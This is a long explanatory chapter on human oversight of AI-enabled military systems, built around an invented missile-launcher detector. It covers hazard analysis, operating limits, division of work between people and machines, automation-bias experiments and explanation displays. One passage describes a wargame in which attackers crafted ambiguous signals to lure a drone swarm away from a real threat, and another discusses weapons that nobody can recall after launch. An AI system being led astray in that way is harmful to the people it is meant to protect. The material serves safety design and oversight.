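The force's own success has caused this change, and analysts could easily miss it. They receive 218 alerts a week instead of 288, which might look like an improvement. Statistical checks on the video may not help much, because nearly all of the vehicles look the same as before. But an analyst who still expects one alert in three to be real will be far too ready to believe the next one.

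### Tracing how an action could lead to harm

After listing the conditions, analysts can work out how they combine by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. STPA is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. In one case from the handbook, a Navy pilot followed test instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Engineers had programmed the software to substitute a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

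The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept. For the launcher detector, these include civilian deaths and an attack by an undetected launcher. The team then names the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A hazard must be something designers or operators can control. They cannot stop a builder from driving a crane truck through the sector, but they can keep the truck off the target list. One hazard is therefore that the target list contains a vehicle that is not a launcher. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that every vehicle on the list must be a launcher.

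The next step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. In this invented unit, the commander orders strikes from the target list, the analyst decides which vehicles go on it, and the detector sends the analyst alerts. Each person acts on a mental picture of the situation, which may be wrong. The drawing alone can reveal faults, such as a commander who orders strikes but cannot see how old the images are.

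The analyst's main command is to nominate a vehicle. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- *Someone does not give it when it is needed.* The analyst fails to nominate a real launcher.
- *Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances.* The analyst nominates a vehicle when it is a civilian crane truck.
- *Someone gives it too early, too late or out of order.* The analyst nominates a launcher after it has driven away and a bus has parked in its place.
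- *It stops too soon or goes on too long.* This applies only to continuous commands, such as keeping the camera on a vehicle while a strike is under way.

The crane truck is worth following through. The description of the unsafe action gives the vehicle's true identity and leaves out what the analyst believes. Beliefs come in at the last step, when the team asks why a competent analyst would nominate a crane truck:

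- The analyst may not know that most of the launchers have gone and that only 8% of alerts are now correct. The screen could show what share of recent alerts proved right.
- The alert may contain only a cropped still, in which the crane's boom looks like a launch tube. The analyst needs the source video and preferably a second angle.
- Standing orders may tell analysts to nominate anything above a certain confidence score. The unit should change the order.
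- The analyst may spot the mistake and withdraw the nomination, but the message may never reach the commander. The system should then require an acknowledgement and hold the strike until one arrives.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. That a commander will check the action is only an assumption, much like the assumption that Patriot crews would catch misclassified aircraft.

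McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, applied a related method for investigating accidents to the loss of the Tornado. The crew wrongly believed that a missile was coming at them and that the encrypted identification signal alone would reveal any friendly aircraft. McCarthy also examined battalion headquarters, which had not told the battery to narrow its missile criteria, although it could have passed the instruction by voice through the neighbouring battery and the crew could have entered the new criteria by hand. McCarthy worked largely from the published summaries of the official inquiries, so the account of headquarters is partly reconstruction. Still, it identifies something a person could have done before the Tornado took off, which is more useful than telling crews to be careful.

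Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that in comparisons it has found every cause that older methods found, and many more. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at the Software Engineering Institute with less encouraging results. Defenders used a security version of STPA to protect a drone swarm that was guarding a base, while attackers used a modified form of it to plan their attacks. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and ten were at least partly successful. One attack exploited the drones' programmed response to ambiguous signals by creating such signals to lure a drone away from the real threat, and the defenders had no defence against it. A single exercise cannot establish a general success rate, but this one is a good reason to have a second team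 plan attacks on the system before treating the list of hazards as finished.

### Writing limits that people can check in the field

The team can now write the operating limits, which engineers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. Each limit should be something the operator can check during the mission. "Daylight, with no cloud below the drone" is a better limit than "adequate visibility", because two analysts can disagree about whether visibility is adequate and neither can prove the other wrong.

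*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) describes limits on when and where a system operates and how it behaves, which a commander can combine with pre-set responses and criteria for aborting. Listing the permitted conditions is safer than listing the prohibited ones. If a unit has only a list of prohibited conditions and dust storms are not on it, its detector stays on during a storm, whereas a unit with a list of permitted conditions stops relying on the detector until someone has tested it in dust.

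Forbidden uses need their own list, because people can misuse a system even when the weather and other conditions are suitable. The most likely misuse of the launcher detector may be to treat a lack of alerts as proof that a road is clear. This would be unsafe because the detector misses one launcher in ten and does not detect anything else.

Here is a scope statement for the detector, short enough to fit on one page. All of its details are invented.

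| Item | Launcher detector, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Point out vehicles in drone video that may be missile launchers |
| Users | Imagery analysts who have passed the detector course |
| Goal and task | Find launchers. The analyst examines the source video for each alert and decides whether to nominate the vehicle |
| Equipment | Ground computer, and daylight video from one model of unarmed drone |
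| Surroundings | Roads and dry farmland in one mapped sector, with about 10,000 vehicles a week, of which about 100 are launchers |
| Opponent | Uses two known types of launcher, sometimes under netting. Tests did not cover purpose-built decoys |
| Measured performance | 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate. At the expected base rate, 31% of alerts are correct |
| Operating limits | Daylight; no cloud below the drone; no snow on the ground; drone between 1,500 and 3,000 metres above the ground; inside the mapped sector; within 90 days of approval |
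| Forbidden uses | Sending alerts directly to a weapon; nominating a vehicle without viewing the source video; treating a lack of alerts as proof that no launcher is present; estimating whether civilians are nearby |
| Exit conditions | Any operating limit no longer holds, or fewer than 20% of a week's alerts prove correct |
| Fallback | Analysts search the video by eye, starting with known launch sites, and tell the commander that coverage has dropped |

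According to the base-rate formula, precision at the tested error rates falls to the 20% threshold when about 55 launchers remain, so the unit would stop relying on the detector well before precision reached 8%. Another unit might choose a different threshold, depending on how many alerts its analysts can properly examine. It is important to choose the threshold in advance, because during a campaign there will always be an argument for relying on the detector for another week.

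### Recording the assumptions

Several entries in the scope statement are assumptions that could stop being true. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording such assumptions and checking them during operation. Their example is the collision-avoidance system on airliners, whose designers assumed that every nearby aircraft would carry a working transponder. The system gives no protection against an aircraft without one.

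In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers had assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey the collision-avoidance system if it contradicted the air traffic controller, and that two controllers would be on duty. Neither assumption had held for some time before the accident. Apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that the airline gave the training, or whoever was responsible was not doing it. Every assumption therefore needs an owner, identified by name or post, and a sign that would show the owner it no longer holds.

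| Assumption about the launcher detector | Owner | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| About one vehicle in 100 is a launcher | Intelligence officer | Fewer than 20% of a week's alerts prove correct |
| The enemy uses only the two known types of launcher | Intelligence officer | Troops or another sensor find a different type |
| Civilian traffic resembles the test data | Head of the test team | One kind of vehicle, such as a harvester, causes repeated false alerts |
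| Analysts view the source video before they nominate | Shift supervisor | The log shows nominations without anyone opening the video |
| The analyst can reach the commander while a strike is pending | Communications officer | A radio check goes unanswered |

Leveson and Thomas distinguish actions that keep an assumption true from actions that prepare for its failure. Locking the nomination button until the analyst opens the source video would be an action of the first kind, and rehearsing a search by eye would be one of the second. They also suggest naming "signposts" in advance, meaning events that should trigger a fresh check. For the launcher detector, a ceasefire, a move to a new sector and the first snowfall would all be good signposts.

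A similar table for Patriot in 2003 would have included the assumption that friendly aircraft answer the electronic challenge. According to the Defense Science Board, many training exercises had already shown that the encrypted identification system performed poorly. An owner with the authority to act on those results could have insisted on a second means of identification before the war began.

### Whether anyone can specify a war in advance

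An experienced officer may find this naive and expect a specification written in peacetime to be wrong within days. The enemy chooses where to fight and adapts, equipment arrives late, and units end up doing jobs that nobody planned for. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge part of this difficulty. When jamming or the speed of an attack prevents people from supervising a system in real time, control set in advance may be the only option. To be meaningful, that control has to account for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that could come up.

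Nobody can describe a war completely, but operating limits only have to describe the conditions for which the team has evidence and specify what people should do outside them. The team can write that the detector's test results do not apply to snow in the sector or to a third type of enemy launcher, even though the officer cannot predict whether either will occur.

The Patriot case also suggests that planners can know more than the objection allows. The most important feature of the air traffic in 2003 was the huge number of coalition aircraft, which the coalition itself was flying. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, and the British inquiry noted that a procedure that accounted for the Patriot batteries might have sent it another way. Enough was also known about the threat from Iraq for the inquiry to say that the missile criteria should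 have been tighter.

Narrow limits can keep a system from being used when it is needed. Tighter criteria might have let through a missile that Iraq was not known to have, and crews facing a mass missile attack may need the automatic operation that was poorly suited to conditions in 2003. The launcher detector would be off in snow even if launchers were most active then. Commanders will be tempted to stretch limits that keep a useful tool out of action, so a team needs a quick way to test new conditions and extend use step by step, or people will extend it on their own without testing.

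Limits also give little protection against an opponent who adapts to them, because a new decoy can fool the detector on a clear day, at a permitted altitude and in a permitted sector. The exit condition based on confirmed alerts would reveal some of these errors, but only after analysts had found that the alerts were wrong. It would miss camouflage that stops the detector from raising alerts at all, so the unit also has to search some of the unflagged video by eye.

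An exit condition is useful only if the fallback works. A munition without a working radio link has to break off by itself when it reaches its limits. If people are the fallback, they need to stay in practice. Patriot crews had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and an order to switch to manual control would not have restored their skill at tracking aircraft. The analysts who use the launcher detector should therefore spend some of their shifts searching without it, even when conditions are within every limit.

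## Dividing the work between people and machine

An analyst who searches drone video by eye has a different job from one who checks a detector's alerts, even if both are looking for the same launchers. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for choosing which tasks go to people and which go to a machine. Teams often make this choice by default, automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to the operator.

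### Why lists of strengths are not enough

In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast responses, repetition, calculation and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

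These lists go out of date, since software now recalls more facts than any person can, but they still give a reasonable first draft of how to divide the work. In the invented launcher example, the software would watch 10,000 vehicles a week without tiring, and the analyst would judge whether a flagged vehicle was a launcher or a crane truck. However, a list treats the job as separate tasks that can be reassigned without affecting one another.

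Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected that assumption in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. They argued that people and machines do not have fixed strengths that let a designer simply substitute one for the other. Automating one task changes the remaining tasks and creates new ones, along with new ways to fail. Designers should therefore ask how people and automation will work together, as well as who does what.

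With the launcher detector, the analyst examines only 288 vehicles a week, but the remaining work is harder. The easy cases have gone, and most of the flagged vehicles are ones the software has mistaken for launchers. The analyst also sees much less of the ordinary traffic from which analysts learn to spot something odd, and has the new task of noticing when the detector has stopped working well.

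### What each side must observe, predict and direct

In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed coactive design, a method that starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Designers go through the job step by step and ask what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. The machine must be able to observe the person too, because software that cannot detect whether an analyst is busy will interrupt at bad moments.

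Here is how a team might fill in the answers for the launcher detector. All the details are invented.

| Step | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the roads | The analyst sees which roads the camera has covered, and when | The analyst knows where the drone will go next | The analyst can send the drone back to a road |
| Flag a vehicle | The analyst sees the source video | The analyst knows which vehicles often cause false alerts | The analyst can silence repeated alerts about one parked crane |
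| Examine the alert | The software registers which alert the analyst has open | The software estimates when the analyst will be free | The software can interrupt if another flagged vehicle drives off |
| Nominate the vehicle | The commander sees the age of the image and the analyst's doubts | The commander knows how long another check would take | The analyst can withdraw the nomination, and the commander can hold the strike |

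If the team cannot fill in a cell, either a feature is missing or the team should give that step to someone else.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. The soldiers said they felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight, and some objected to the extra work of approving many of its actions. The trial was small and recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which can differ from how much they really had. Still, it suggests that showing operators where a robot is may do more for control than adding another approval button.

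Armies already use briefings before a mission to help commanders predict what their subordinates will do. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two kinds. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. For a detector, a rough equivalent could be to run it on last week's video and display every vehicle it would have flagged. If these included combine harvesters, the commander would know to expect similar false alarms.

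In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest listing every point at which information or a command passes between person and machine, to judge the division of work before anyone builds the system. Analysts ask how each exchange could fail, then trace the causes upstream and the effects downstream. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, but small changes in the data alter the recommendation so often that the controller cannot follow it. The controller may then ignore the software or accept its plan without understanding it.

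The analysis shows that the controller can't use the software's advice in the time available, even though that allocation seems safe because the controller makes the decision. This problem is a reason to make the output steadier or remove the software from that step. But the analysis is a desk exercise, and Larwood and colleagues offer no evidence that it finds more faults than older methods.

### Four patterns and how they fail

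Van Diggelen and colleagues describe reusable arrangements called team design patterns. Their main rule is that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made. They admit that the boundary is blurred. A guided torpedo clearly carries out a human decision, but it is less clear whether an uncrewed boat does so when it attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

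In the simplest pattern, the machine advises and the person decides, as when software estimates the damage a strike would do to nearby buildings. The person needs time, some independent information and enough explanation to know when to disagree. Without these, people tend either to follow the advice blindly (automation bias) or to ignore it.

When the person supervises, the machine does the work and the person watches for anything morally sensitive. This requires close attention through long periods when nothing happens. Van Diggelen and colleagues call acting as a failsafe dull and time-consuming, and a bored supervisor can miss a morally sensitive situation. This arrangement is also incomplete until someone has decided what the supervisor does after noticing one.

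Planners can also split a task in advance so that the machine gets only morally neutral work. Before a surveillance flight, for example, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone applies that rule. This works only if planners foresee the sensitive cases and the drone detects civilians reliably. It fails when work that looked neutral turns out to involve a moral choice. Choosing a search route, for instance, is a navigation task that also determines whose homes the camera films.

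In the takeover pattern, the machine works alone until a person notices that the situation has become morally sensitive and takes control. In a variant, software detects this and alerts the person. Either way, the person must be available, understand what is happening and have time to act. None of these conditions is met when a self-driving car suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The person then takes the blame for a fault in the design. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

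Handovers are dangerous partly because the machine tends to give up control just when the work gets hard. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an AI system whose authority changes during an hour of strike planning:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The system's authority rose gradually for about 30 minutes, then trust collapsed and the system abruptly lost its authority. The weights help explain why the withdrawal came so late. At the start, trust adds 0.18 and uncertainty subtracts only about 0.09, so authority keeps growing until trust and shared awareness have almost gone. The numbers are assumptions and can't be used to estimate how often real teams fail this way. But the example shows that a gradual rule can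 still produce a sudden handover, and designers should test for that.

### Two patterns applied to the launcher detector

The scope statement for the launcher detector already uses the advice pattern, which works if analysts are free to reject most alerts. A supervisor who treats a high rejection rate as poor performance would stop the pattern from working, even if the software stayed the same.

Now suppose the unit adds a takeover. The drone searches by itself with one camera, and at each alert the analyst takes over a second camera to follow the flagged vehicle. Assume twelve hours of daylight a day, a single analyst post and ten minutes for each check. The 288 alerts take up only 48 of the week's 84 hours of daylight, but if they arrive at random, 57% will come while the analyst is still busy with an earlier one. The average wait is nearly seven minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive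 away.

Cutting each check to five minutes would reduce the average wait to one minute, so a unit under pressure will be tempted to do it. A better handover would keep the second camera on the newly flagged vehicle whenever the analyst has finished with the previous one, and would start with a replay of what the analyst missed. The unit could also add a second analyst at busy times or search fewer roads.

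### Supervisor or teammate

In supervisory control, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Engineers have long described such arrangements with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person what it is going to do in time for them to stop it. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, point out that the scale gives no proper guidance on how to choose a level or adapt it to different contexts.

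They find four weaknesses in supervisory control:

- Operators who mostly watch lose track of the situation.
- A fixed division of tasks stops fitting when the surroundings change.
- People come to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a long time.
- Designers concentrate on keeping the system performing and neglect legal and moral reasons to stop it.

The first weakness can make itself worse. Operators who lose track of what is happening and get out of practice intervene badly, and their organisation responds by automating more of the job, which leaves them with even less practice.

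Tsamados and colleagues prefer human-machine teaming, in which roles change during the work. They set four requirements for it. People and machine need a shared picture of their tasks, roles and limits. They must communicate changes, such as a malfunction, to each other. Each must sometimes commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it is a warning sign. They also need conventions, which develop as they work together repeatedly.

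Tsamados and colleagues' case is strongest for foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These models can produce so many kinds of output that a supervisor cannot list in advance what would count as abnormal. The launcher detector produces only one kind, so a supervisor can monitor it with a few simple measures. Tsamados and colleagues accept that supervisory control may become the main approach again if developers move to more predictable models.

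The evidence for teaming is also thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of which took place in laboratories with simulated tasks. They also acknowledge that teaming research has focused more on performance than on control. Evidence that a team works faster does not show that its human members could have stopped a mistake.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, which shares its title with the Software Engineering Institute's white paper, he argues that people bear responsibility for outcomes and so must be able to anticipate what their machines will do. He would rather build "supertools" and "active appliances". His examples include the digital camera, which contains a lot of AI but lets the user choose the picture, and the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers. He thinks this approach suits armed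 forces especially well because they depend on responsibility within a chain of command.

Military doctrine gives some support to this objection. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares what machines can do with the principles of mission command, under which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. It concludes that machines could accept defined risks but could not take part in mutual trust, because a machine cannot return a commander's confidence. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) similarly argues that machines have only bounded autonomy, just as people have only bounded rationality.

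Much of what teaming researchers ask for does not depend on calling the machine a "teammate". A tool can display its status, announce its next action and record what it did. Shneiderman asks for similar features, including the equivalent of a flight recorder. But the word "teammate" can give people false expectations. A human colleague looking for launchers in a snowstorm would probably mention the snow, whereas the detector will keep producing alerts unless engineers have built in a check for snow. A commander who expects a warning from it will therefore wait too long.

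The tool model also assumes that a person directs the machine, as a photographer decides when to take each picture. This is a weakness because nobody can direct a drone that has lost its radio link.

### The handler model

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people treat AI systems as something between a tool and a colleague, much as soldiers treat combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but knows from long experience what is likely to make it misbehave, and is responsible for the decision to let it off the leash. Wood argues that with opaque AI, too, familiarity matters more than a full explanation of how the system works. He wants handlers to regard the system as a collaborator, although he does not think it is an agent.

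The handler model requires extensive training. Future handlers would take part while engineers were still training the system. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order the system's use, but the handler would have to halt a strike that seemed too dangerous to civilians. Afterwards, handlers would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. Buying finished software and giving analysts a two-day course would fall far short of these requirements.

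Wood points out several limits to the analogy. A dog's mistake affects one place, but a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Dogs fail through fear or frenzy, whereas AI systems fail through programming errors, jamming or poisoned training data, so handlers have to watch for different signs. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood offers the model as a sketch and leaves the practical details to later work.

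Familiarity also has limits. The analyst who uses the launcher detector sees its false alerts every day and could develop a good sense of what causes them, but doesn't see the launchers it misses. An update can also make this experience out of date immediately, because a retrained model may look the same but fail on different cases. A unit that adopted the handler model would need to show its handlers examples of missed targets and requalify them after major updates.

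Wood also holds the handler responsible for what the AI does. That is fair if the handler knew the risk and had the power to stop the system. If the AI went wrong because of bad data that the supplier never disclosed, holding the handler responsible would put them in the moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### Control before launch

A handler on the spot can halt a strike, but jamming or the speed of an attack can make that impossible. Hepworth and colleagues therefore want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts by itself within the commander's intent. Devitt had introduced that term in *Meaningful human command* (2023), which proposed "advance control directives", in which people would authorise certain bounded actions for a range of scenarios before deployment. These resemble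 the directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak.

Wood makes a detailed case for such control in another article, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026). He argues that requiring a person to supervise every attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It would also count against long-range artillery, since no one can redirect an ordinary shell in flight. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an expert archer who senses the wind changing and shoots during a lull. The archer controls the shot without being able to steer the arrow. For Wood, control depends on people setting the rules that the weapon follows.

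Control of this kind depends on several conditions:

- The deployer limits the attack to a place and time where civilians are unlikely to be present.
- Range, payload and a timer that deactivates the weapon limit what it can do.
- The target settings suit what its sensors can reliably distinguish.
- The weapon does not learn during use.
- The deployer knows its weaknesses and acts in good faith.

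Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. A responsible deployer would keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be using their machinery.

But farmers often work at night during the harvest. If rain is forecast and they start early, a rule that was sound at launch exposes them to attack, and the deployer cannot call the weapon back. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the trade-off in deciding in advance: people have more time to think, but the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation in which the weapon will act.

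The risk grows with the length of the mission. Suppose the assumption that no civilians are in the area fails at random, once every 100 hours on average. The chance that it fails during a one-hour mission is about 1%. Over a day it is 21%, and over three days 51%. These figures are invented, but they show why a short time limit on the mission can matter as much as a good sensor.

Wood could reply that a deployer who ignored the harvest had control and used it negligently, like someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. That reply establishes who is responsible, but it does not protect the farmer or cover a deployer who checked carefully before circumstances changed. Advance rules can keep people answerable for an attack, but oversight in the sense of monitoring and intervention also requires a way to stop it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) goes further and argues for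 prohibiting weapons that nobody can override, while accepting some that a person supervises.

A total ban seems too broad because it would cover short engagements in simple surroundings. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire by itself at fast incoming missiles. Crews use that mode in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Advance control is much harder to justify for a weapon that circles over farmland for hours.

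For such weapons, van Diggelen and colleagues propose a pattern that combines advance rules with a human decision at the last moment. If the link to the operator fails, the weapon should abort the attack. An enemy who learns this can stop the weapon by jamming the link, but commanders should accept that weakness wherever civilians might enter the area after launch.

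## Designing the operator's check

A person's review may make no difference even when the radio link works and a weapon waits for a response. An analyst could look at every alert from the hypothetical launcher detector and approve them all because nothing on the screen gave a reason to reject any. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person at the end of a targeting process can be "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision.

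### What lets a review change the outcome

A review can prevent a mistake only if the analyst has a way to discover it and their refusal stops the strike. Gaube and colleagues similarly hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have the control to do so.

To discover a mistake, the analyst needs independent evidence, such as the source video or data from a second sensor, and enough time to open and consider it. A cropped still shows only what the detector reacted to, so the analyst may make the same mistake as the detector.

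The analyst must know how the detector fails, which is hard to guess because its mistakes differ from a person's. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was told in a question that a surgeon was a boy's father, yet answered that the surgeon was his mother, because its training data contained many versions of a riddle with that answer. An analyst who expects the detector to struggle only with distant or blurred vehicles may approve its mistaken identification of a crane truck filmed in perfect light. Training should therefore include examples of the detector's real errors.

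Refusing an alert has to be easy, because it is usually the right decision. Of the detector's 288 weekly alerts, 198 are false. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a 40-second form, the analyst spends 2.2 hours a week filling in forms to refuse false alerts. A better screen has one button for "not a launcher" and another for "cannot tell", and records a refusal if the analyst does not respond.

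The unit also must not penalise analysts for rejecting alerts, since even an analyst who made no mistakes would reject 69% of them in an average week.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators of reliable automation therefore have to handle the hardest cases with less practice.

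*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, applies Bainbridge's argument to current AI. It cites an experiment in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. It also describes a 1985 China Airlines flight on which the pilots relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the plane fell 30,000 feet. Airlines now routinely add faults to simulator sessions so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand.

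The same thing could happen with a better launcher detector. Suppose engineers cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% and kept its sensitivity at 90%. The analyst would see 90 real launchers and about ten false alerts a week. Precision would rise from 31% to 90%, but the analyst's weekly chances to practise rejecting an alert would fall from 198 to about ten. The remaining false alerts would probably be the vehicles that look most like launchers.

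The upgrade would still be worth having. If the analyst approved one in ten false alerts before the upgrade and approves half of the harder ones afterwards, the number of wrong vehicles reaching the target list falls from about 20 a week to five. But the analyst's check then removes only 50% of the detector's false alerts, down from 90%, so a commander who still relies on the old figure has less protection than expected.

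### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the software gave no alert. Experiments have mostly measured errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an initial answer, and in most rounds they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which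 the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for those with a little, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

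Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants also had little skill of their own to rely on. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. This is a reason to teach analysts to recognise launchers before teaching them about AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice and civilians in 9.0%. These shares include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance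 of following it and civilians 18.2%, according to the statistical model.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in a real unit, but in the experiment that adviser was wrong just as often. A reassuring label can therefore increase reliance even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

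The comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%, although the statistical model adjusted for this. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which matter for the launcher detector because it misses ten launchers a week.

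Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. This figure is probably too high, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of rounds is about what one would expect if it included those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Still, rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

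In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated decisions about killing and then received random feedback from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20% in both experiments. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying someone as an enemy. This gives some hope that people resist bad advice more when following it would mean killing.

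An aid can also fail to help people who use it sensibly. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve their performance, even when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst who feels sure about an alert may therefore need a second opinion more than a rested one who has doubts.

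### Explanations and confidence displays

Operators with calibrated trust in the launcher detector believe roughly one in three of its alerts under the approved conditions, and do not rely on it at all in snow.

An analyst's stated trust may not show whether they have reached this point. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave participants an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but reported trust did not differ between the groups.

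Whether an explanation helps people notice an AI's errors has so far depended on the task, as three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found. In the first, 27 people solved abstract visual puzzles in stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it without making them more accurate.

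In the second experiment, 100 people worked on similar puzzles, and the AI was right 60% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw a written explanation from a language model found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. That difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. None of the extra displays significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

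The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty people answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. Showing probabilities did not help. Even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

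The difference may arise because a verbal argument can be checked line by line, which makes it easier to verify than a verbal account of a visual pattern. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports this, finding that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in its question-answering task. For a launcher alert, "tube longer than the cab, visible at 14 seconds" would therefore be more useful than "strong resemblance to a launcher", because the analyst can check that moment in the video.

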